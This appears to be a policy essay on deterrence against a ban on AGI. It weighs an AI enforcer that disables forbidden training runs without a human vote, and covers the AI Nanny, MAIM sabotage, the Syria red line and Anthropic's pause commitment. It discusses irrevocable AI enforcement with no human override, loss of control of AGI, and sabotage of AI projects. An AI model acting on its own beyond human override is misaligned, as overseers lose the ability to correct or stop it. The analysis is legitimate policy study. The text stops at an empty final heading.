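# Autonomous enforcement of AI development limits as a credible commitment device

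## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Autonomous enforcement of AI development limits is a proposal for policing an international ban on dangerous AI. States that agreed not to build certain systems would hand enforcement to an AI enforcer, an AI system that detects forbidden development and acts to stop it without waiting for a human decision. This is meant to be more credible to would-be violators than a promise by governments to respond to violations.

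The ban considered here covers artificial general intelligence (AGI). *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, uses the term for AI that can do every task at least as well, and at least as cheaply, as any particular human. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) gave two reasons why states might want to restrain work toward AGI. The first is that it could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design their own successors at a growing pace, and an accident during this process could kill everyone. The second is that the process could go well for the state that started it and leave that state able to disarm its nuclear-armed rivals.

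Suppose a treaty against AGI is in force and one signatory secretly starts a forbidden training run, the long computation on thousands of specialised chips that produces a new AI model. Three weeks later, monitors notice a data centre drawing far more power than its declared work needs. When a council of governments meets, some members want to destroy the site and others want to send inspectors first. The accused state says it is modelling the weather and hints that it will retaliate if anyone interferes. One council member has an election coming, and another buys its gas from the violator. The training run continues during the council's deliberations, which may or may not end in a vote to act.

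Suppose instead that the signatories had installed an AI enforcer that could shut such a project down, for example by disabling the chips. When the readings cross a threshold that the treaty set years ago, the enforcer disables the chips without a vote.

The claim is that the second arrangement deters better because it does not depend on political will. Even if the enforcer and the council had the same evidence and could do the same damage to the project, a potential violator deciding whether to start would think the enforcer more likely to respond.

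### Why anyone believes a threat

Deterrence means discouraging an act by giving the other side reason to expect a bad outcome. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes, contrasts it with compellence, which is pressure on someone to do something or to undo something already done. To deter, one side can set up a tripwire and do nothing unless the other side crosses it, but a compellent demand needs a deadline because the target will otherwise stall. A ban on AGI mostly calls for deterrence, since the best outcome is a training run that never starts. By the time the council in the example meets, it has to rely on compellence, and the violator benefits from delay.

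Slantchev points out that a threat burdens its maker when it fails, whereas a promise does so when it succeeds. Once a threat has failed, the forbidden act has already happened, and the threatener has to choose between a response that may hurt it too and doing nothing. Sanctions hurt the states that impose them, and a missile strike may start a war. A government that considers only the consequences from then on may well prefer to let the matter drop, and the violator can work this out in advance. This is why a commitment needs to be credible, meaning that others believe its maker will carry out the promise or threat when the time comes. They will believe it if they expect the maker to have a reason to follow through at that time, or no way to avoid it, and the maker's sincerity when making the commitment does little to convince them.

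A little arithmetic shows where automation is supposed to come in. Let *d* be the probability that monitors detect a violation, and let *r* be the response probability, the chance that a detected violation actually meets with enforcement. The violator then faces enforcement with probability *d* × *r*. Say that an undisturbed project is worth *G* to the violator and that a project which meets with enforcement costs it *L*. If staying within the treaty counts as zero, cheating is a bad bet when

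*d* × *r* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If *G* and *L* are equal, a violator is deterred only if enforcement is more likely than not. (All the numbers here are invented.) If monitors catch 80% of violations and the council acts on one in four of those, the violator faces a 20% chance of enforcement and goes ahead. Raising *r* to 1 increases that chance to 80%, and the violator is deterred. This increase in *r* is the only benefit claimed for automation. Automation by itself doesn't raise *d*, so if monitors catch only 40% of violations, cheating is still worthwhile even when the response is certain. Nor does it reduce *G*. A state that values AGI at nine times what it would lose is deterred only if it expects enforcement with a probability above 90%, which is impossible with an 80% detection rate even if every detected violation meets a response.

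The inequality also assumes that the enforcer leaves innocent states alone. False positives, in which it acts although no violation took place, break this assumption. A state that expects to suffer whether or not it complies has less reason to comply.

The loss *L* can come from punishment or denial. Deterrence by punishment threatens to hurt whoever does the forbidden thing, as economic sanctions do. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, as the enforcer that disables the chips does. Denial seems much better suited to AGI. Shulman and Armstrong observe that states can punish a violation of a nuclear treaty after the fact, whereas a covert intelligence explosion could leave the violator strong enough to withstand any later sanctions. If that is right, a late response is worth about as much as none, and *r* should count only enforcement that arrives in time. A council that eventually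 decides to act can still be too late.

Denial also slightly reduces the credibility problem. Punishing a violator brings the punisher few direct benefits once the damage is done, but halting a training run midway still removes the danger, so governments would have a reason to follow through. The strength of the doubt about political enforcement therefore depends on how much governments would lose by intervening and how sure the council is of its findings.

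### Three arrangements

*Political enforcement* happens only if leaders decide to act when someone finds a violation. Most proposals for a ban work this way. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes an international body to monitor AI projects and enforce a ban on large training runs. Violators would face sanctions or the destruction of their infrastructure. The paper draws on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours halting AI development. Even if such a body were well funded and detected violations quickly, someone would still have to order enforcement. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposed stand-off in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI, also requires someone to order the sabotage.

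*Automatic enforcement with an override* takes effect under a preset rule once a trigger condition is met, unless people use an agreed procedure to stop or reverse it. A deadlocked council therefore no longer lets the violator escape, as it would under political enforcement, because the response goes ahead unless the council agrees to override it. Governments already accept mild versions of this in trade policy. Slantchev notes that many countries have procedures that automatically impose tariffs on a trading partner that subsidises its exports. The credibility of the response depends on how the override works. If a single head of government can cancel the response within ten minutes, the violator will direct its threats at that person, and the arrangement will have gained little over a council vote. If cancelling takes a large majority of mutually suspicious states, the response is close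 to certain.

Under *irrevocable automatic enforcement*, nobody, including the enforcer's makers, can call off the enforcement or change its rule. Slantchev describes the general type as an extreme way of constraining one's own choices. For it to succeed, he says, the system must retaliate by itself, nobody must be able to stop it once it is activated, and its owner must be able to show the opponent that it exists and that the owner cannot change it. The best-known example is the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's imaginary Doomsday Machine, which would automatically destroy the world in response to an attack. Slantchev thinks full automation is very dangerous if there is even a small chance of error. A warning system sensitive enough to catch a real attack will sometimes react to an innocent event, such as a satellite falling into the atmosphere, so he concludes that sound judgement will generally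 need a human in the loop.

Both automatic arrangements need a trigger written in advance, which a violator can try to work around. Slantchev uses the strategists' term "salami tactics" for a series of steps each too small to set off the threatened response. If a rule bans training runs above a certain size, for example, a developer could do a run just under the limit and then another that builds on the first. Leaders using their judgement can decide to respond to the accumulated steps, but a preset rule covers them only if whoever wrote it foresaw the tactic or gave the enforcer enough discretion to recognise evasion. If the enforcer has that discretion, the violator has to guess how it will interpret its instructions.

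### Where the idea of an AI enforcer comes from

In the film *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), a visitor from space explains that other planets have given a race of robots irrevocable power to act against any aggressor, and that Earth must live peacefully or face destruction. Engineers have proposed something similar for defence. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann revive the "active shield" that Eric Drexler proposed in 1986 against weapons built with advanced nanotechnology. In their version, a decentralised network of automated watchers monitors everyone, including the other watchers, and takes immediate physical action to end noncompliance at an early stage. Humans would see the monitoring data only when it met criteria agreed beforehand. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann call the aim "mutually assured survival" and contrast it with deterrence by the threat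 of nuclear retaliation. The contrast is partly a matter of words, though, because a shield that reliably stops attacks also discourages people from attempting them, which is known as deterrence by denial.

The fullest early description of an AI system with this job is the "AI Nanny" in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. It would be an AGI somewhat more intelligent than people, connected to worldwide surveillance and in control of a large force of robots. It would delay the Singularity, the point at which superhuman AI drives technological change beyond human control, until people understood how to bring it about well. Its built-in goals would include preventing the development of any technology that threatened its ability to do its work. It would also be strongly inhibited from altering those goals and required to hand over to a more intelligent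 AI within 200 years. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel's 2012 academic paper on the idea, allows for a version that would prevent the Singularity permanently.

Of the three arrangements, the AI Nanny is closest to the irrevocable one. Goertzel includes softer checks: the system should avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose, and should stay open to the suggestion that it has misread its goals. But these are also goals inside the machine, which applies them as it understands them, and nobody outside holds an override. Goertzel answers "Oops" to the objection that someone might spot a fatal flaw just after the system starts, when it would be too late to undo the mistake. He also considers the worry that the developers might secretly build in a way to make the system obey them alone, and suggests that an open, international and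 democratic project would make this less likely. This worry matters as much for deterrence as the flaw does, because a rival that suspects a hidden override must again guess at the will of whoever controls it.

Goertzel argues for a Nanny on the grounds that regulators are slow and unsophisticated, that technology lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and that people will become less and less able to monitor it all. These reasons have little to do with credible threats. In the notation above they are mostly worries about *d*, since he proposes a machine because humans could not spot the violation in time. The deterrence argument for a machine is instead that humans might spot the violation and do nothing.

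People also disagree about whether such a system could be built safely. The wiki entry *Nanny AI* reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in programming a "Friendly" AI, one that is dependably good for humanity. Goertzel had already rejected the stronger claim that a Nanny would be harder to build than a Friendly AI. He argued that keeping an AI's goals fixed while it radically improves itself is a much deeper problem than building a system that barely modifies itself. That seems a fair reply to the stronger claim, but it doesn't answer Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection, because a machine with worldwide powers and no off switch needs the right goals from the first day, whether or not it ever improves itself.

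Shulman and Armstrong had raised the possibility of AI enforcement in the same year, in a couple of sentences. If early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers might use the systems to enforce safety regulations, giving themselves a chance to "go slow" on the steps that followed. This kind of enforcement doesn't require other states' agreement, because the winner imposes it.

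*AGI and Lock-in* comes much closer to the deterrence argument. It mainly argues that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years. The designers could store the goals in AI minds able to judge new cases, keep many copies in different places, and regularly reset working systems to a version they had already tested. One of the paper's examples is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. The paper also suggests that parties who disagree about values but can accept a compromise might jointly design AI systems that embody it and equip them to enforce it, with military capabilities if appropriate. Such systems could provide "a solution to commitment problems".

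They also explain how an institution like this could work without political will. Many governments have fallen, they point out, because soldiers or security forces joined a coup or stood aside and let it happen. If AI systems that reliably share the institution's goals do all the essential work, the institution doesn't depend on human supporters who could defect. The same reasoning applies to an official who might hesitate to order a strike on a data centre.

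*AGI and Lock-in* argues that such an institution is feasible, and says less about whether anyone would want it. It is less confident that AI systems can hold their goals over long periods than it is about storage and copying. It also assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, which an enforcer facing several hostile great powers might lack. The paper argues that a system guarding against weapons of mass destruction need not settle every borderline case as its makers would have, so long as it stops the flagrant ones and rarely interferes with normal life. That may be enough in a world with one dominant institution, but between nuclear-armed rivals, a single mistaken strike on an innocent data centre could be a disaster. The paper does leave room for something like an override, since it favours institutions that are stable against everything except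 a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting.

The deterrence argument for an AI enforcer connects these proposals to three literatures that developed separately. The theory of threats comes from Cold War strategists, especially Thomas Schelling and Kahn. The problem of detecting cheating comes from work on arms control. Newer work asks what binding commitments AI systems themselves could make. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* classifies the mechanisms, and others worry about commitment races, in which each party hurries to bind itself first so that the others must adapt. The combined argument is that leaders facing a violation will often have reasons to hold back, that violators know this, and that a machine following a preset rule has no such reasons. According to this argument, the machine deters better, provided that the violator knows about it,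 believes that it works as described, and cannot hide from it.

This approach is awkward for a ban on AGI. Goertzel's Nanny is itself an AGI, and *AGI and Lock-in* describes institutions for a world where AGI already exists. If the enforcer has to be that capable, a treaty banning AGI must permit one, and every signatory must trust the people who build it. A narrower system that could monitor data centres and disable chips but do little else would avoid this contradiction. However, it would have less of the judgement that both proposals rely on to distinguish violations from innocent anomalies.

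## Why a threat that needs a political decision may be doubted

### The violator's calculation

The condition for deterrence, that *d* × *r* must be greater than *G* / (*G* + *L*), comes from averaging over the violator's two possible outcomes. It loses *L* with probability *d* × *r* and otherwise gains *G*, so on average cheating is worth

(1 − *d* × *r*) × *G* − *d* × *r* × *L*.

Cheating pays whenever this sum is positive, and rearranging it gives the condition.

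Suppose the prize is worth 10, the violator loses 20 if the project is stopped, and monitors catch 80% of violations. Then *G* / (*G* + *L*) is 10/30, or about 0.33, and dividing by 0.8 gives a minimum *r* of about 0.42. A council could therefore deter the violator by acting on slightly under half of the violations it knew about. If the prize were 100 instead, *G* / (*G* + *L*) would be 100/120, or about 0.83. Since *d* × *r* can't rise above 0.8, the violator would go ahead even if the council responded to every detected violation.

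| Prize *G* | Loss *L* | Detection *d* | *G* / (*G* + *L*) | Response probability needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.05 | above 0.06 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.33 | above 0.42 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.3 | 0.33 | even 1 is too low |
| 100 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.83 | even 1 is too low |
| 100 | 30 | 0.8 | 0.77 | above 0.96 |

Automation can therefore make up for a mild penalty, but not for weak detection or a very large prize. With a prize of 100 and 80% detection, a council that responds 42% of the time has to inflict a loss of about 200 to deter anyone, while a response that is certain has to inflict a loss of just over 25.

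The prize from AGI may well be very large. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the race to AGI with a nuclear standoff. In its nuclear model, a first strike succeeds with probability π and wins a prize *V*. If the strike fails, the attacker suffers destruction *D*, and it loses *I* whether or not the strike succeeds. Striking makes sense only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π. With *D* at 100 and *I* at 1, the prize has to exceed about 12 when the strike is 90% likely to succeed, but 910 when it is only 10% likely to. Submarines and other protected weapons keep π low, which deters a first strike. For AGI, the paper assumes that a state which builds and controls it will dominate its rivals in every domain, leaving none able to retaliate.

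Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner's advantage would be so complete. In *Against racing to AGI*, they argue that rivals might keep up by stealing the leader's models, and that an intelligence explosion might leave no state in control at all. If they are right, *G* is smaller and enforcement could work in more cases.

Detection may also become harder over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A ban on training runs above a set size would then have to cover smaller and smaller clusters of chips, which are easier to hide. Even an enforcer that was certain to respond to every violation it detected would respond to a shrinking share of all violations.

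The formula assumes that governments care only about average outcomes, but real leaders may be more or less cautious than that. It also values compliance at zero, which is too high if a state suspects its rival of cheating. Suppose the state expects to lose 5 by complying while the rival builds AGI. Successful cheating would then avoid that loss as well as win the original 10, so the prize becomes 15, and the *r* needed to deter cheating rises from 0.42 to 0.54. Doubts about enforcement can therefore reinforce themselves, because a state that doubts the council will stop its rival also has more reason to cheat.

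### What makes leaders hold back

Political enforcement is likely to be weakest against the states whose violations would matter most. A council can punish a small state at little risk to its members, but several of the states best placed to build AGI have nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders who wanted to disable an American AI project would have to consider this threat, and might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. A violator can lower *r* further by threatening massive retaliation against anyone who interferes. Wildeford and Delaney consider this a risky but real option for the United States.

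The evidence will often be poor as well. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Analysts can just as easily underestimate a rival. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, R1, that had needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. Leaders who know that their intelligence services make both kinds of error have good reason to ask for more proof. Some of the hesitation that lowers *r* is therefore sensible, but it still benefits a violator.

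Salami tactics, in which a state advances in small steps, make it even easier for its rivals to hesitate. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes how a leading state could add chips and enlarge its training runs so gradually that its rivals never see a sudden change that clearly calls for action. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field.) At each step, the rivals would weigh the full risk of a war against the modest benefit of preventing one more small increase, so waiting would usually look wiser.

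Enforcers would be tempted to settle the matter quietly if the violator were an ally, such as one that hosts their military bases or manufactures their chips. Everyone else would then learn that the treaty binds some states more than others. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect even allies to be gravely concerned if a state let AI systems design their own successors with little oversight, because an AI that escaped control would threaten them too. That seems right for allies who think such an accident is likely, but those who mainly fear a hostile state winning the race may be pleased that a friendly one is ahead.

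A violator can also wait for an election, since a new government may abandon the policy of enforcing the treaty. If there is a 10% chance of this each year, the policy has about a 39% chance of lasting nine years. That is below the 42% needed in the example with a prize of 10, even if the original leaders would certainly have acted.

Finally, the enforcers may want AGI for themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that armed forces want the same hazardous abilities that a halt would forbid. When a violation is discovered, a council member can try to stop it, or can treat it as proof that the treaty has failed and start its own AGI project. Barnett adds that AI companies will lobby against restraint and that economies may come to depend on AI. Both would strengthen those in each government who prefer to start a project.

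These reasons compound. Suppose five governments must all agree before anyone acts, and each would independently agree 90% of the time. All five would then agree only 59% of the time. A 30% chance that they cannot settle what the evidence shows lowers *r* further, to 0.41. The threat therefore fails against a violator who is deterred only when *r* is above 0.42, even though none of the five governments is weak-willed.

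### A red line in Syria and a promise to pause

The best-known recent case of a doubted threat is the American "red line" over chemical weapons in Syria. In August 2012 President Barack Obama said he would change his calculations about the Syrian civil war if he saw "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons being moved or used. By June 2013 his administration had concluded that the Syrian government had used sarin, a nerve agent, several times on a small scale, killing 100 to 150 people. It responded by promising military support to the opposition. On 21 August a much larger sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. The United States prepared air strikes, but on 29 August the British parliament voted against taking part, and Obama then asked Congress for approval. Neither the full House nor the full Senate voted on the request.

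The Syrian case involved several of the pressures described above, including small steps, a vague threshold and a partner that pulled out. If the United States hesitated over Syria, which had no nuclear weapons, a violator of an AGI treaty might reasonably expect it to hesitate over a great power.

While Congress was still considering the request, however, Russia and the United States agreed a plan under which Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons and gave up a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes. The Syrian government presumably thought the strikes might still happen. It also kept or rebuilt some of its chemical weapons capability. After another sarin attack in April 2017, a new American president, Donald Trump, fired cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase within days, so a change of government can raise *r* as well as lower it. An automatic response in August 2013 would have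 been more credible beforehand, but it would have removed the chance to call off the strikes in exchange for the stockpile.

A second case is an AI company's promise to restrain itself. In September 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks from its systems (Anthropic, 2026). According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The wording was slightly softer. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a sentence under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fall behind.

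Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced a binary trigger with more flexible responses. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member wrote that the company would no longer be "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering toward them, and he orders the sailors to ignore him if he begs for release. Anthropic had not given anyone else the job of enforcing its commitment, and it could rewrite the policy whenever it wished. By the end of May, it had revised the new version three more times.

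The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some no longer trust any AI company's safety promises. Anthropic accepted that damage to its reputation, so the prospect of embarrassment was evidently not enough to make it keep the promise. Its situation differs from a treaty member's, since it is a company under commercial pressure and it promised to stop itself rather than threatening to stop someone else. But in both cases, a preset trigger adds little to *r* if whoever set it can remove it before it matters. Competition gave Anthropic a motive to do so, and a treaty member that suspected its rivals of cheating would have the same motive.

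### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states will enforce limits on one another without a treaty. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that makes a bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, because the state might lose control of its AI, or might keep control and use it against them.

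The sabotage would escalate in stages. Rivals would begin with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unconnected with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the great powers are already in this position because AI projects are so vulnerable. Burying a large data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could still sabotage the site during construction.

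They also suggest that states make the standoff safer by telling each other what each step of escalation means, placing data centres far from cities, accepting inspections, and agreeing not to fortify their projects. They also propose joint off-switches, which go some way toward automatic enforcement. Otherwise, MAIM relies on individual national leaders to decide on enforcement, which at least avoids the risk of a deadlocked vote.

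The critics argue that such an attack would achieve too little. *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), divides a threat's credibility into capability and will, and argues that the capability is lacking. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering and could return to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the simulation exercises that the essay describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. A delay is a small *L* compared with the prospect of dominating the world.

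Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Doubts about capability then lead to doubts about will, because if limited sabotage cannot stop a project, the threat has to include something much bigger, which leaders will be much less willing to order. Mazarr proposes that the two powers promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that they make their societies more resilient so that neither side feels forced to strike first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also propose resilience as a way to deter conflict.

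The other main objection, raised by Wildeford and Delaney, is that AI development has no red line as easy to recognise as a nuclear attack. MIRI concludes that the most promising candidate for a red line, an "intelligence recursion" in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human help, comes too late. A state could already be running such systems for ordinary software work and might convert them to AI research faster than a rival could respond. MIRI also finds the plan circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a state can't tell when to carry out the threat without inspections.

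Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that MAIM works only among leaders who already believe in it. A government that had never taken the danger seriously wouldn't expect an attack on its data centres, so the threat wouldn't restrain it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answered these criticisms in September 2025. They say critics keep comparing MAIM to nuclear retaliation, when its purpose is to disable a project before it becomes dangerous. It therefore doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike, and it doesn't matter if the victim can't identify the saboteur. They defend intelligence recursion as a usable red line because most projections have it taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring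 a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test that threshold even though nobody knows exactly where it lies.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat helps even if a state races anyway. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow its research, and if it also refused to negotiate, its rivals would learn what kind of state they faced. The early steps of escalation would show how serious the rivals were. Hendrycks and Khoja think that many of the risks blamed on MAIM come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM.

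Hendrycks and Khoja are persuasive about retaliation and attribution, and vague lines clearly can deter. But a vague line deters only if the other side believes that someone is willing to act, and critics doubt that anyone would be willing to attack a nuclear power. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states will be fighting for survival and that norms will adapt once leaders see this, which is a forecast about what leaders will come to believe. Their defence of ambiguity is also hard to reconcile with automated enforcement, because a leader can leave a rival guessing and decide later, but the trigger for an automatic response has to be set in advance.

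Delaney gives rough probabilities for this dispute, with China as the state threatening sabotage and the United States as the leader in AI. He puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence at 70%. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it did so, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. His estimate of the chance that China would attack is the closest thing in this debate to an estimate of *r*, though it is one analyst's judgement. Combined with 80% detection, it makes *d* × *r* equal to 0.48, which would be enough to deter a violator with a prize of 10 and a loss of 20, but far too low if the prize were 100.

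### Whether fear of AGI would supply the will

These doubts about political enforcement may be exaggerated, because a treaty banning AGI could exist only in a world where governments took AGI very seriously. Barnett concedes that leaders might be unwilling to commit to using force against violators, but he argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to use force. He considers a lack of enforcement one of the more reversible threats to future control of AI, whereas he thinks continued progress in algorithms would be almost impossible to undo.

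This argument is serious because governments that signed such a treaty would have given up a technology that might have made them richer and militarily stronger, which few would do without a strong reason. A violation would revive the danger that persuaded them to give it up. Syria's chemical weapons didn't directly threaten the existence of the United States, so American hesitation in 2013 is weak evidence of how a government would behave if it believed that a foreign training run could kill its entire population. Such a government wouldn't need a machine to make it respond. It might also forgive an ally less readily, since a misaligned AI would be just as dangerous if an ally built it.

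Still, the leaders who face a violation may not share the fears of those who signed. If the treaty works, years will pass without a disaster, and younger politicians may wonder whether there was ever much danger. Some states will have joined because a powerful neighbour insisted, or because they were behind in AI development and wanted to slow the front-runner. Fear also doesn't help a council determine whether the power readings at a site come from a forbidden training run or a weather model. Barnett's argument is strongest in the early years of a treaty, for a flagrant violation that every member recognises.

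Katzke and Futerman (2024) go further in *The Manhattan Trap*, suggesting that rational states would need little enforcement. They start from the assumptions that people use to justify a race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about their own survival. They argue that, on those assumptions, racing is a terrible idea even for the likely winner. Rivals would have reason to attack before the project finished. If the makers lost control of a system able to overwhelm the world's armies, it would be a mortal danger to them. If they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow their own government.

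Katzke and Futerman therefore model the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. In their illustrative figures, each state gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will comply with probability *p*, complying is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Complying is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/9, and even patchy verification could provide that much trust. Against a rival that is certain to comply, cheating is worth 8 less than complying, so *G* is negative and a rational state stays in the treaty even if *r* is zero.

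They also doubt that a commitment device could do much good, since no realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. An enforcer that reliably disabled forbidden projects would partly avoid this objection, because it would limit what a violator could get without needing to change what the violator wanted.

Whether treaties need force behind them depends on whether winning the race alone is better than mutual restraint. In the standard argument for racing, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out in order to reject, a lone winner gets 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side. Each state then does best to race whatever the other does, so treaties need force behind them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the winner's 4 to a 3 because they doubt that it could dominate everyone else, which removes the temptation to race. They warn readers to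 take only the order of such figures seriously, but governments may disagree about the order. A state that trusts its own engineers to control a superintelligence will rank the outcomes differently from one that doesn't, and a single capable state that prefers winning alone is enough to cause a crisis.

In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. A government that cares only about national survival and considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction will choose to build. Restraint would become the safer choice only if verification brought the suspected risk of Chinese cheating below 10%.

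Their case against enforcement relies partly on enforcement. They argue that racing is unattractive in part because rivals would respond with force, and they suggest that the prospect of such a conflict "may be enforcement enough". The credibility of that threat depends on political will. A violator that thought its rivals would stand by would still have to fear losing control of its AI and upheaval at home, but it would not have to fear conflict with them.

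The more willing governments already are to act on violations, the less automation could add to deterrence. With a loss of 20 and 80% detection, as before, a reluctant council that acts on a quarter of detected violations deters only states that value the prize at less than 5. If fear of AGI raised *r* to 0.8, as Barnett's argument suggests it might, the council would deter states that value the prize at less than about 36. If a response were certain, the limit would be 80, and states that value the prize more highly would still cheat. Replacing the reluctant council with an automatic enforcer would therefore also deter states that value the prize between 5 and 80, but replacing the frightened council would additionally deter only those between about 36 and 80.

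## How removing the choice makes a threat believable

### A game with two moves

A small game explains why a violator might estimate *r* at zero, and how the states behind a ban could raise it to one without becoming more willing to face the risks of enforcement.

A developer, meaning a state able to build AGI, moves first and either complies with the ban or violates it. A council of governments sees any violation and either holds back or acts. The payoffs are invented, but the developer's are the same as in the earlier example, with a prize of 10 and a loss of 20.

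| What happens | Developer | Council |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer complies | 0 | 0 |
| The developer violates and the council holds back | +10 | −10 |
| The developer violates and the council acts | −20 | −15 |

Game theorists solve such a game by starting with the last move. After a violation, the council loses 10 if it holds back and 15 if it acts (perhaps because the violator would retaliate), so it holds back. The developer can work this out before it moves and therefore expects 0 from complying and +10 from violating, so it violates. The council has the means to act and may have sworn to do so, but neither changes the result.

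If the council can act before the developer decides, it can install an AI enforcer that acts on every violation and that nobody can switch off. The developer then loses 20 if it violates the limit and nothing if it complies, so it complies. The council ends up with 0 instead of −10 because it gave up the option to let a violation go unpunished, which it would otherwise have used.

Suppose instead that the council loses only 5 by acting, because it can disable the violator's chips with little risk of a war. After a violation, the council acts, because it would lose 10 by letting the violation stand. The developer foresees this and complies. Installing the AI enforcer changes nothing in this case, because the council would have acted anyway. When everyone knows the payoffs, binding oneself helps only if acting brings a larger loss than letting the violation stand.

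The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of this reasoning during the Cold War. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) uses "threat" only for a statement that you will do something you would prefer not to do when the time comes. If you would want to do it anyway, Schelling suggests calling the statement a "warning". For example, telling a trespasser that you will shoot is a threat, because you would rather not, while telling him that you will call the police is a warning.

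Some American defence threats were easier to believe than others. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling remarks that nobody doubts that federal troops would defend California, but that he has heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France. Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017) explains the difference. A country hit by a nuclear attack has a strong motive for vengeance, so its threat to retaliate is easy to believe. In Europe, however, the Soviet armies were stronger, and the Western allies had no way to hold West Berlin. The United States was threatening a nuclear response that might amount to national suicide.

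A developer may not know which kind of council it faces. If it thinks there is a probability *q* that the council would lose only 5 by acting, its expected payoff from violating is 10 × (1 − *q*) − 20 × *q*, or 10 − 30*q*, which is positive whenever *q* is below 1/3. In this version of the game, *r* is the developer's estimate of the probability that the council's loss from enforcing would be small enough for it to act. A council that intends to act can still fail to deter a developer that thinks it won't, so an automatic device would help even that council. Schelling notes that even a truthful warning can be hard to convey credibly.

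### When binding oneself pays

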